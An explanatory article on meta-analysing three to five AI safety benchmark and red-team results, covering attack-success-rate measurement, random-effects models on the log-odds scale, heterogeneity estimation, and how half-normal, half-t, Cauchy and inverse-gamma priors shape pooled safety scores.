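# Pooling a Handful of AI Safety Evaluations: How Much the Prior on Between-Benchmark Heterogeneity Decides

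## What is being pooled, and what does a pooled safety score estimate?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with rules for running and scoring them, that measures how often an AI model behaves in a harmful or unwanted way. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use "benchmark" only for standardised datasets, tasks and metrics that allow comparison across models and over time, and "evaluation" more broadly for assessing how a model behaves. In a red-team study, people or other models try to provoke the unwanted behaviour, for instance by rewording a request the model would otherwise refuse. The result of either kind of test is usually a percentage.

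An evaluator may have several such percentages for one model family (the related versions of a model that one developer releases) and want a single figure for a safety report or a release decision. Statisticians call the combination of separate studies meta-analysis, and much of the literature on it comes from medicine. The methods also apply to AI safety, but having only three to five results creates a serious problem, because the pooled figure, and especially its uncertainty, can then depend on what the analyst assumed beforehand about how much benchmarks differ from one another.

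### From a model's answers to a rate

The most common red-team result is the attack success rate. A tester turns a harmful goal, such as obtaining instructions for a phishing website, into one or more prompts. A scorer then labels each of the model's answers as a success or a failure of the attack. The scorer may be a human, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model with a written rubric. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer labels as successes.

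That definition leaves some choices unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are the share of goals reached, and that a goal may count as reached if any one of many attempts succeeds. They examine a comparison in which one jailbreaking method (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 sampled answers per goal, and the lower score came from a single answer. If one try works 1% of the time, 392 independent tries yield at least one success with probability 0.98, so the two scores estimate different things.

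Scorers also make mistakes. Let α be the true rate of unsafe answers, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the scorer catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is then TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). If the true rate is 10%, a scorer that catches 90% of unsafe answers and flags 10% of safe ones will report about 18%. Here, the "true result" of a benchmark therefore means the rate that its own scorer would report over unlimited items and runs. That rate may differ from the rate of harmful behaviour, and pooling does not correct the difference.

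### Two hundred benchmarks, a handful of results

There are many AI safety benchmarks, but any given model has published results on few of them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026, and *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210. Only seven of the 195 are in Solanke's "Popular" tier, roughly those that the research community treats as standard. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) tabulates results for seven prominent 2025 models on nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks, and most of the cells are empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run internal tests, but they rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. In the related field of social impacts, which includes bias and privacy, Reuel and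 colleagues reviewed 186 release reports and found developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. Outside evaluators reported more thoroughly, though not necessarily on the model version that matters for a given decision.

To be usable, a published result must measure something close enough to what the other results measure for their average to mean anything. Metrics with the same label can still differ. Among attack-success metrics, Solanke finds some that count raw jailbreaks, others that remove duplicate strategies and others that grade severity. A usable result also needs a standard error, but Yu and colleagues report that benchmarks typically give point estimates without confidence intervals. In 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed, however, the main or only metric is a pass–fail proportion, so an analyst can approximate its standard error from the number of items. An analyst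 could also run the missing benchmarks, but 137 of the 195 in Solanke's catalogue have stale code repositories.

Nobody has counted how many results survive all these filters for a typical model family. Three to five is a realistic expectation.

### The model in two lines

The standard tool for pooling such results is the normal random-effects model, which Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, write in two lines:

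y_i ~ N(θ_i, σ_i²)

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b, and i numbers the benchmarks. In the upper line, y_i is the observed result on benchmark i and θ_i is the true result. They differ by sampling noise, whose typical size is the within-benchmark standard error σ_i. A benchmark with many items has a small σ_i. Analysts usually treat σ_i as known, although they estimate it from the same data.

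The lower line describes how the benchmarks' true results vary around a pooled mean μ, the average over the population of benchmarks from which the observed ones are assumed to come. The standard deviation of those true results is the between-benchmark heterogeneity τ. The line assumes that the benchmarks are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst, before seeing the results, has no reason to expect a higher value from one benchmark than from another.

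Combining the lines gives y_i ~ N(μ, σ_i² + τ²). The evaluator sees only the total scatter and must infer τ from the part that the sampling errors do not explain.

If τ is zero, every benchmark has the same true result and the observed results differ only because of noise. This common-effect model suits repeated measurements of one physical constant. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, consider it rarely defensible in the biomedical and social sciences, where studies differ in their populations, interventions and outcomes. Safety benchmarks differ in at least as many ways.

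### Why rates move to the log-odds scale

A normal distribution is unbounded, but a rate must lie between 0 and 1. If the pooled mean is 10% and the heterogeneity τ is 10 percentage points, the model implies that 95% of true results lie between about −10% and 30%. Röver and colleagues advise suspicion whenever τ is not well below a quarter of the width of a bounded scale, and suggest a transformation in such cases. The usual choice for rates is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 10% becomes −2.20. An increase of 1 on this scale raises a rate of 10% to 23%, and a rate of 50% to 73%.

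For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error on the log-odds scale is approximately 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). The approximation fails when there are no successes, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. In that case, the analyst can replace the upper line of the model with a binomial distribution for the raw counts and keep the lower line.

### What τ does to the weights

For a given τ, and with no outside information about the pooled mean μ, the best estimate of μ is a weighted average of the observed results. Each benchmark's weight is 1/(σ_i² + τ²), the inverse of its total variance.

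| Benchmark | Successes / items | Rate | Log-odds | σ | Weight if τ = 0 | Weight if τ = 0.5 | Weight if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 / 400 | 10% | −2.20 | 0.17 | 51% | 36% | 34% |
| B | 30 / 150 | 20% | −1.39 | 0.20 | 34% | 35% | 34% |
| C | 15 / 50 | 30% | −0.85 | 0.31 | 15% | 29% | 32% |

At τ = 0 only sampling noise matters, so the 400-item benchmark gets half of the weight. As τ grows, the differences in σ become small relative to τ, which is the same for all three benchmarks, and each weight approaches a third. The pooled estimate, converted back to a rate, rises from 15.2% to 17.9% and then to 18.4%.

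The interval around it changes much more, widening from 12–18% at τ = 0 to 10–29% at τ = 0.5 and 7–42% at τ = 1. The same pattern appears in real data from six cohort studies of a genetic variant and blood pressure, which Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) discuss in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*. Allowing for heterogeneity cut the largest study weight from 31% to 24% and raised the smallest from 5% to 9%. The average barely changed, from −0.45 to −0.44, but its variance more than doubled, from 0.008 to 0.019.

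### Prior, posterior and credible interval

A Bayesian analysis treats τ, like μ, as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the analyst sees the data, and it describes which values the analyst considers plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well each value accounts for the observed results, and rescales the product to give the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with posterior probability 95%, given the model and the prior. Credible intervals differ from classical confidence intervals in how often they are guaranteed to contain the truth. Röver and colleagues explain that credible intervals do so at the stated frequency on average over the prior, so they may contain the truth too often for some values of τ and too seldom for others.

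The posterior for μ is in effect an average over the possible values of τ. Each value implies its own weights, estimate and interval, as in the example above, and counts in proportion to its posterior probability. A prior that favours small values of τ therefore pulls the posterior for μ towards the narrow interval of the common-effect model.

### Four things a pooled score may mean

Suppose the evaluator knows that τ = 0.5 and has no prior information about μ. "Pooled score" can still refer to four different quantities. The table gives each one for the invented benchmarks, calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back to rates.

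| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average over these three benchmarks, equal weights | 18.6% | 14.9–22.9% |
| Mean μ of the wider population | 17.9% | 10.5–28.9% |
| True result on a new benchmark | 17.9% | 6.4–41.0% |
| True result on benchmark A | 10.6% | 8.0–14.0% |
| True result on benchmark B | 19.7% | 14.3–26.4% |
| True result on benchmark C | 26.2% | 17.1–38.0% |

The average over the fixed set is the narrowest of these because it covers only A, B and C. Estimating it requires neither τ nor a wider population, and its only uncertainty is sampling noise. The plain average of the three rates is 20%; averaging log-odds and converting back gives a slightly different number. HELM Safety, a standardised test suite described by Stanford HAI, reports a mean score of this general kind over benchmarks for social bias, harassment, adversarial conversation and other risks.

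An alternative to equal weights is the inverse-variance average, 15.2% in the example, which Rice and colleagues defend as a legitimate summary of the studies at hand even when their true results differ. They call the assumption behind it the fixed-effects model, in the plural, to distinguish it from the common-effect model, which produces the same number. Stevens, in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, points out that what this average estimates depends on the variances of the studies a reviewer happens to find. This is a drawback for safety benchmarks, since Benchmark A would get half the weight because its makers wrote 400 prompts, regardless of how important the harm it covers is.

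The population mean μ is an average over all the benchmarks that might exist. Its interval is wider than the one for the average of A, B and C, because three benchmarks are a small sample. Narrowing it much would require more benchmarks, not more prompts per benchmark. If A, B and C each had unlimited prompts and kept their observed rates, the uncertainty about their own average would vanish, but the interval for μ would still run from 11.5% to 28.7%.

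*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a parallel distinction within a single benchmark. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy" is its accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

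A precise estimate of μ does not show how much effects vary between studies. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no heterogeneity, with 80 artificial studies whose effects varied widely but were constructed to give the same mean and standard error. A reader who saw only the pooled mean could not tell a consistent treatment from one that helps in some settings and harms in others. Readers often mistake μ for "the overall effect", and Higgins and colleagues regard the prediction for a new study as potentially the most relevant result of a meta-analysis.

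The new-benchmark prediction adds the scatter of individual benchmarks to the uncertainty about μ. For a given τ, its variance is τ² plus the squared standard error of μ, which is why its interval runs from 6% to 41% around the same central value. A cautious reader of a safety report wants to know what would happen on another test of the same general kind, and this prediction comes closest to estimating that.

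The remaining quantities are the true results on the observed benchmarks. Unlike separate analyses, the model applies shrinkage, which moves each estimate from the observed rate towards the pooled mean by a fraction σ_i²/(σ_i² + τ²) of the distance. The estimate for benchmark C, which has only 50 items, moves 28% of the distance on the log-odds scale, from 30% to 26.2%, and its interval narrows from 19–44% to 17–38%. The estimate for benchmark A moves 10% of the distance. With a very large τ the estimates would stay at the observed rates, and with τ = 0 all three would equal the pooled mean.

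The choice among these quantities can determine a release decision. Suppose a release policy limits the attack success rate to 25%. In the example, the probability of exceeding that limit is below 1% for the average over the three benchmarks, 9% for μ, 24% for a new benchmark and 59% for benchmark C. An evaluator could report any of these as the probability that the model family breaches the policy, and each would be the correct answer to a different question.

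### Absolute rates and contrasts

The pooling described so far uses absolute rates. Medical meta-analysis instead mostly pools the difference between treated and untreated patients within each trial. The equivalent for AI evaluation is a contrast, meaning the difference on the same benchmark between two models or between two conditions, such as a safety filter switched on and off.

Suppose that the predecessor of the invented model had attack success rates of 18%, 33% and 46% on A, B and C. The new model's rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, so its odds of failure are about half its predecessor's on every benchmark. Each model's absolute rates vary widely across benchmarks, but the heterogeneity of the contrast between the models is close to zero. Many differences between benchmarks, such as how difficult their prompts are to resist, affect both models alike and cancel out when the models are compared.

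A pool of absolute rates has no such protection. In medical terms, it consists entirely of baseline risks, the event rates patients would have without treatment. Higgins and colleagues mention that some meta-analysts assume a distribution for baseline risks as well as for effects, and call this an unnecessary constraint that they prefer to avoid. An evaluator who pools attack success rates cannot avoid it, because the baselines are what the evaluator wants to estimate.

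In a contrast, a scorer's errors cancel only if they are alike for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the scorer is 80% accurate on each. The expected scores are 46% and 60% because the mix of missed attacks and false alarms differs. Halved odds may also mean a fall from 46% to 30% or from 2% to 1%, so an evaluator who has to check a model against a fixed limit still needs the absolute rate, with all its heterogeneity.

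## Why do three to five benchmarks say so little about how much benchmarks differ?

An evaluator who reports an absolute rate needs a value, or at least a plausible range, for the between-benchmark heterogeneity τ. Three benchmarks provide a sample of only three for estimating τ, no matter how many prompts each contains.

### The likelihood of τ

The algebra is simplest when all k benchmarks have the same standard error σ. Each result y_i then has variance v = σ² + τ² around μ, and the joint density of the results is proportional to

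v^(−k/2) · exp(−Σ(y_i − μ)²/(2v))

The sum of squares equals S + k(ȳ − μ)², where ȳ is the average of the results and S is the sum of their squared deviations from that average. Only the term k(ȳ − μ)² contains μ. An analyst with no prior information about μ can integrate over all its values, which contributes a factor proportional to v^(1/2). This leaves the marginal likelihood of τ:

L(τ) ∝ v^(−(k−1)/2) · exp(−S/(2v)), with v = σ² + τ²

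The exponent contains k − 1 because the deviations from an average always add up to zero, so any two of three deviations determine the third. Three benchmarks thus provide two independent pieces of information about τ, and five provide four.

The likelihood is highest where v equals S/(k − 1), the ordinary sample variance s² of the results. If s is greater than σ, the peak is at τ = √(s² − σ²). Otherwise it is at τ = 0.

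The likelihood curve is nearly flat around τ = 0 because it depends on τ only through τ². Suppose three results vary exactly as much as expected from sampling noise alone, so that s = σ. The likelihood at τ = σ/2 is then 98% of its value at τ = 0, compared with 82% at τ = σ and 45% at τ = 2σ. With five benchmarks, the figures are 95%, 68% and 20%. For benchmarks with 150 items and rates near 20%, τ = 2σ means true rates mostly range from 10% to 36%. Three results that agree this well are therefore only about twice as likely if the benchmarks have the same true rate as if their true rates differ by that much.

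For large τ the exponential term approaches 1, and the likelihood falls only as τ^(−(k−1)). At k = 3, doubling τ divides the likelihood by four. At k = 2 the likelihood falls as 1/τ, so slowly that the area under the curve is infinite. A flat prior on τ therefore needs at least three studies to give a usable posterior, as Röver and colleagues point out. With exactly three studies, the posterior still has an infinite mean.

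### How wide the range is

If σ is negligible, S/τ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval for τ as a multiple of the observed standard deviation s.

| Benchmarks | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × s | 6.3 × s |
| 4 | 0.57 × s | 3.7 × s |
| 5 | 0.60 × s | 2.9 × s |
| 10 | 0.69 × s | 1.8 × s |
| 20 | 0.76 × s | 1.5 × s |

Adding benchmarks narrows the interval for τ mainly by lowering its upper end. The invented benchmarks A, B and C, with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, have s = 0.68 on the log-odds scale, so the interval runs from 0.35 to 4.3. If τ were 0.35, 95% of true rates in the wider population would lie between about 10% and 31%. If τ were 4.3, they would spread across practically the whole range from 0% to 100%.

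Real data can be just as uninformative. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, examined three studies of organ rejection in children after liver transplants. The Q-profile method, which keeps every τ under which the weighted scatter of the results would be unsurprising, gave a 95% interval from 0 to 5.4. Their Bayesian intervals also started at zero, but ended at 0.94 with a half-normal prior of scale 0.5, 1.65 with a half-normal prior of scale 1, and 3.37 with a uniform prior between 0 and 4. The three studies had barely moved these upper limits, since the priors alone put 95% of their probability below 0.98, 1.96 and 3.8.

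### Estimates of zero

Classical methods usually replace the whole range of τ with a single estimate. The most widely used estimator is DerSimonian and Laird's moment estimator, which *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (Huang, Röver and Friede, 2025) writes out in full. It starts from Q, the sum of squared deviations from the common-effect estimate, each divided by its σ_i². If τ is zero, Q is k − 1 on average. The estimator subtracts k − 1 from Q and rescales the difference to estimate τ², setting any negative result to zero.

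If all the benchmarks have the same standard error σ, the formula reduces to s² − σ², where s is the standard deviation of the results, so the estimate is zero whenever s is less than σ. For three benchmarks this happens with probability 1 − exp(−σ²/(σ² + τ²)), which is 63% if τ is zero, 39% if τ equals σ, and still 18% if τ is twice σ.

Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, found the same pattern in 15,000 simulations of pairs of studies. With 25 patients per study, the estimate of τ was zero in 68% of runs when there was no heterogeneity, in 47% when τ was 0.5 and in 29% when τ was 1. It was also zero in four of their five real pairs of trials, although they had reason to suspect heterogeneity in all five.

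With a zero estimate, a random-effects analysis becomes a common-effect analysis without anyone deciding that it should.

### The Hartung–Knapp interval

The usual 95% interval for μ extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and treats the estimated τ as if it were known. Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed two changes. They multiply the squared standard error by

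q = Σ w_i(y_i − μ̂)²/(k − 1), with w_i = 1/(σ_i² + τ̂²)

which compares the actual scatter of the results with the scatter that the estimated τ implies. They also replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a Student-t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This is 2.78 for five benchmarks, 3.18 for four, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two.

For benchmarks A, B and C, the moment estimate of τ is 0.63 and the pooled rate is 18%. The usual interval runs from 9% to 32%, and the Hartung–Knapp interval from 4% to 54%. Both use the same three results and estimate of τ. The Hartung–Knapp interval is wider almost entirely because it accounts for that estimate having only two degrees of freedom.

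The method can also make the interval too narrow, because q is small when the results happen to agree closely. *White matter hyperintensity burden and post-stroke cognitive impairment*, a meta-analysis of four studies, found a pooled odds ratio of 2.87. Q was 0.85, where 3 would be expected from sampling noise alone. The usual interval was 2.10–3.92. The Hartung–Knapp interval, which is meant to be more cautious, was narrower, at 2.19–3.76. A modified form prevents this by never letting q fall below 1, and it gave 1.73–4.75.

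### Why I² does not help

Many meta-analyses report I², the share of the total variance that comes from heterogeneity. It equals τ²/(τ² + σ̃²), where σ̃² is a typical within-study variance, so it depends on how large the studies are as well as on how much they differ. If τ is 0.5 and rates are near 20%, I² is 67% for benchmarks with 50 items and 98% for benchmarks with 1,000, even though the benchmarks differ from one another by the same amount in both cases.

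Its estimate is also unstable when k is small. Analysts commonly compute it as (Q − (k − 1))/Q and set negative values to zero. With three equally precise benchmarks and no heterogeneity, the estimate exceeds 50% about one time in seven. If τ equals σ, which makes the true value 50%, the estimate is zero in 39% of cases.

Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, describe three studies of a gene variant in childhood arthritis. Three standard methods each estimated τ as zero, yet the Q-profile interval extended to a τ corresponding to an I² of 90%. The usual and Hartung–Knapp intervals excluded "no association", but the modified Hartung–Knapp interval included it, so the conclusion depended on the method.

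### What simulations found

Medical statisticians have studied this situation closely because it is common in their field. According to *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches*, the median number of studies across 14,886 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, is three. In a simulation the true μ is known, so researchers can measure coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain it.

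In their work on orphan diseases, Friede and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets modelled on each of two meta-analyses, both from the same review of liver transplants in children. One set of simulations used six studies and a true τ of 0.5, and the other used three studies and a true τ of 0.75. With three studies, the common estimators of τ returned zero in 45–52% of runs. The table gives coverage and, in brackets, the mean interval length on the log odds ratio scale.

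| Method | Six studies | Three studies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval, moment estimate of τ | 93.1% (1.28) | 91.7% (2.51) |
| Modified Hartung–Knapp | 98.0% (1.71) | 99.9% (5.58) |
| Bayesian, uniform(0, 4) prior | 99.0% (1.91) | 100.0% (4.84) |
| Bayesian, half-normal(1) prior | 97.8% (1.55) | 98.0% (3.00) |
| Bayesian, half-normal(0.5) prior | 95.5% (1.30) | 94.2% (2.38) |

With three studies, the modified Hartung–Knapp interval almost always contains the true value, but only because it is so wide. Its length of 5.58 on the log scale means that the highest odds ratio in the interval is about 265 times the lowest. Under the half-normal(0.5) prior, the highest is about 11 times the lowest, and coverage is close to the intended 95%.

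This result seems to favor the Bayesian method, but it depends on the true τ being plausible under the prior. For rare diseases, Friede and colleagues recommend half-normal priors with scale 0.5 or 1. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide, Röver and Friede, 2018) tested a wider range of conditions, with up to ten studies, equal or very unequal study sizes, and 2,000 repetitions per setting. Bayesian intervals generally had better coverage than the usual ones. In some extreme scenarios, though, coverage fell as low as 40% for both Bayesian and classical methods, and when heterogeneity was very large, the Bayesian intervals could do slightly worse.

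Unequal study sizes are a particular concern for safety evaluation, since one benchmark may have 50 items and another several hundred. Röver, Knapp and Friede varied the number of studies from two to eleven and included large studies ten times the size of small ones. The original Hartung–Knapp interval worked very well for studies of equal size, but its coverage dropped when sizes differed and studies were few. Duan, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies*, repeated the design with 5,000 simulated meta-analyses and found the same problem. They also proposed new intervals with coverage closer to 95%, some of them shorter than the modified Hartung–Knapp interval. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) reports somewhat better results for the original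 method, with coverage generally close to 95% and slight shortfalls in some settings with very few studies.

None of these methods can extract more information about τ from the results than they contain. Classical intervals either ignore the uncertainty about τ or become wider to account for it, and Bayesian intervals are narrower when the prior excludes large values of τ. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (Röver, Sturtz and colleagues, 2022) describes prior information as always useful and sometimes necessary, for instance with fewer than about ten studies.

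### More prompts do not add benchmarks

Adding prompts to an existing benchmark, or running it again, is usually cheaper than building a new one. Extra prompts reduce σ but leave k unchanged. With the sampling errors of A, B and C included, the Q-profile method gives a 95% interval for τ of 0.27 to 4.3. With unlimited prompts per benchmark and the same rates, the interval would be 0.35 to 4.3. Ten benchmarks with the same observed spread and negligible sampling error would give 0.47 to 1.2.

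Adding prompts helps more when the results agree to within their sampling errors. For three benchmarks with s = σ, the upper limit for τ is about 6σ, so using four times as many prompts, which halves σ, would halve the limit if s also halved. At rates near 20%, going from 200 to 800 prompts per benchmark would then lower the limit from about 1.1 to 0.55.

An evaluator with few benchmarks could split each one into parts, such as categories of harm, but would then be estimating a different quantity from τ. Huang and colleagues do something similar with medical trials, replacing each trial with subgroups such as men and women. This makes zero estimates of heterogeneity less frequent and intervals shorter. But their estimate also picks up differences between subgroups, a bias they accept in exchange for better intervals. Harm categories within one benchmark could differ a great deal while sharing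 its authors, prompt format and scorer, so fifteen categories from three benchmarks are not equivalent to fifteen benchmarks.

### When the standard errors are too small

So far we have assumed that the reported σ is correct. If it is too small, the estimate of heterogeneity includes the excess sampling noise. If the true sampling variance is c times the reported σ², the results have variance cσ² + τ², and subtracting the reported σ² leaves τ² + (c − 1)σ² instead of τ².

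Small benchmarks are one source of this error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used 80,000 simulated evaluations of language models, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, to test the textbook error bar for a proportion, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). At 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. A standard error about 9% too small would produce that shortfall and would add spurious heterogeneity of nearly 0.5σ to a pooled analysis.

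The formula fails when the observed success rate is 0% or 100%, because the estimated standard error is then zero. A common-effect pool of raw rates would give infinite weight to a benchmark with no successful attacks in 50 attempts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior on the rate. For 0 successes in 50 attempts, the Bayesian interval extends to about 7%.

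Repeated runs can cause a larger error. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Running a benchmark several times is a sensible response, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so they are not independent items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), 14 systems attempted 99 programming problems five times each. In the median system, about 74% of the variance lay between problems, so even unlimited reruns could reduce a score's variance only by a factor of about 1.34.

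Counting those 495 answers as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be. Three benchmarks with identical true rates of 20%, analyzed this way, would appear on average to have a τ of about 0.19, as if their true rates ranged from 15% to 27%. These figures come from coding tasks, and the correlation between repeated answers may differ for safety prompts.

The ordinary binomial standard error already includes randomness between runs as well as the choice of tasks, so variation between runs does not by itself prove that an error bar is too small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. A given agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points. The binomial standard error for 500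 independent tasks is about 2 points.

The problem is overdispersion, meaning more variation than a binomial model allows. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found strong signs of it in AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and in Toolathlon, a test of AI agents that use software tools. They replaced the binomial with a beta-binomial, which adds a parameter for the correlation between repeated outcomes. The models' ranking hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, also reports that the beta-binomial fits much better.

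The same difficulty arises when an evaluator asks a judge model for several verdicts on one answer. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), binomial intervals were about a twelfth as wide as beta-binomial ones on one dataset of repeated verdicts. Similar prompts within a benchmark can also distort σ. Llewellyn and Gray make this argument about tests of resistance to attack in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*.

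The interval for μ may still be accurate when σ is too small. With equal standard errors and a given v, the variance of μ is v/k, however v divides into σ² and τ². But τ is then overestimated, so the prediction for the true rate on a new benchmark becomes too wide, and the estimates for individual benchmarks shrink too little towards the mean. The interval for μ also depends on the prior letting τ grow enough to absorb the extra scatter. If σ is too small and the prior holds τ close to zero, the interval becomes too narrow.

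## What does each heterogeneity prior claim, and on which scale?

With three to five benchmarks, the likelihood of τ is nearly flat close to zero and falls slowly at large values, so the prior has most influence in these two regions. The prior's density near zero affects how closely the analysis approaches a common-effect model, and its upper tail limits how much heterogeneity the analysis can estimate when results disagree. Röver and colleagues advise considering the two separately.

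### The common families

The half-normal prior with scale s has density proportional to exp(−τ²/(2s²)). It is nearly flat close to zero but falls very fast beyond about 2s. The half-t prior is also flat at zero but has a heavier tail, governed by its degrees of freedom ν. Its density is proportional to (1 + τ²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2), which for large τ falls only as a power of τ. With ν = 1 it becomes the half-Cauchy, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, and as ν grows it approaches the half-normal. The exponential prior's density declines from zero at a constant proportional rate, so it favours τ = 0 over small positive values more strongly than the other priors do.

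The table compares these families after scaling each to a median of 0.34.

| Prior | Near zero | 95% quantile of τ | Probability that τ exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | flat | 0.98 | 0.006% |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 0.46 | flat | 1.26 | 1.2% |
| Exponential, mean 0.49 | falls immediately | 1.46 | 1.6% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.34 | flat | 4.3 | 11% |

All four priors have a median of 0.34 for τ, but the probability that τ exceeds 2 differs by a factor of more than a thousand between the first and the last.

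Under a bounded uniform prior, every τ up to some limit is equally plausible and anything above it is impossible. Röver and colleagues find such a sharp cutoff hard to justify, though reasonable if the bound is large enough. The improper uniform prior has no limit, so its total probability is not 1. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommended it as a starting point unless there are fewer than about five groups. In Gelman's example of eight experiments on coaching for a school test, the uniform prior worked well with all eight. With only the first three, the posterior for τ had an extremely long right tail that included unreasonably high values. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 test points removed much of that tail and left the rest of the posterior largely unchanged. Gelman later came to prefer a lighter tail, and favoured a half-normal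 prior with scale 1 in a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*.

The Jeffreys prior comes from a formal rule based on how much information the data can carry about a parameter. If all the benchmarks have the same standard error σ, its density is proportional to τ/(σ² + τ²). The density is zero at τ = 0, peaks at τ = σ and then falls so slowly that the prior is improper. The dependence on σ is awkward because an evaluator who quadruples the number of prompts halves σ, and so halves the τ at which the density peaks, although the benchmarks differ from one another as much as before.

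### The trouble with inverse-gamma

Many older analyses put an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on τ², with a small ε such as 0.001. This prior was popular because it is conditionally conjugate, meaning that the posterior for τ² given the other parameters is also inverse-gamma, which simplifies computation. Röver and colleagues point out that full conjugacy applies to a different problem, estimating the variance of directly observed values around a known mean. In that problem, two unequal values prove that the variance is positive, but unequal results in a meta-analysis may be due to sampling noise alone, so τ = 0 remains possible.

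Over the plausible range of τ, the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) density is roughly proportional to 1/τ. As τ decreases towards zero, the density rises to a peak near √(2ε) and then falls to zero. The likelihood does not drop near zero, so the posterior keeps this peak, and the analyst's choice of ε determines where it is. Gelman showed this with the eight coaching experiments, where the posterior for τ closely followed the prior. In the limit as ε approaches zero, the posterior is improper.

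Suppose three benchmarks each have σ = 0.2 and their results vary exactly as much as sampling noise predicts. With an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior, the posterior probability that τ is below 0.1 is 10% for ε = 0.01, 41% for ε = 0.001 and 60% for ε = 0.0001. With a half-normal prior, doubling the scale from 0.5 to 1 lowers that probability only from 28% to 23%. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior also puts 98% of its probability on values of τ above 100, which are absurd on the log-odds scale.

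*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) adds that inverse-gamma priors can badly distort inference when most effects are close to zero. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), however, inverse-gamma priors generally had similar coverage to half-t priors and shorter intervals, although half-t priors gave less biased estimates in most settings. An inverse-gamma prior may therefore work well if the analyst chooses its parameters deliberately. The case against it is strongest when ε is a tiny default meant to be neutral.

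### From a scale to an odds ratio

Röver and colleagues consider small differences in shape less important than the range of τ that receives most of the probability. An evaluator can judge that range by translating it into differences between benchmarks. The difference between two benchmarks' true log-odds of failure has variance 2τ² and a median absolute value of 0.95τ. A τ of 0.34 therefore means that the odds of failure on two randomly chosen benchmarks typically differ by a factor of 1.4. The factor is 2.5 for a τ of 0.98 and 6.5 for a τ of 1.96.

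The next table averages over each entire half-normal prior. Each odds ratio divides the larger odds by the smaller, and the last column assumes a pooled mean of 20%.

| Scale | Median τ | 95% quantile of τ | Median odds ratio between two benchmarks | Odds ratio that 5% of pairs exceed | 95% range of true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 14–28% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 8–43% |
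| 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1.7 | 22 | 3–69% |
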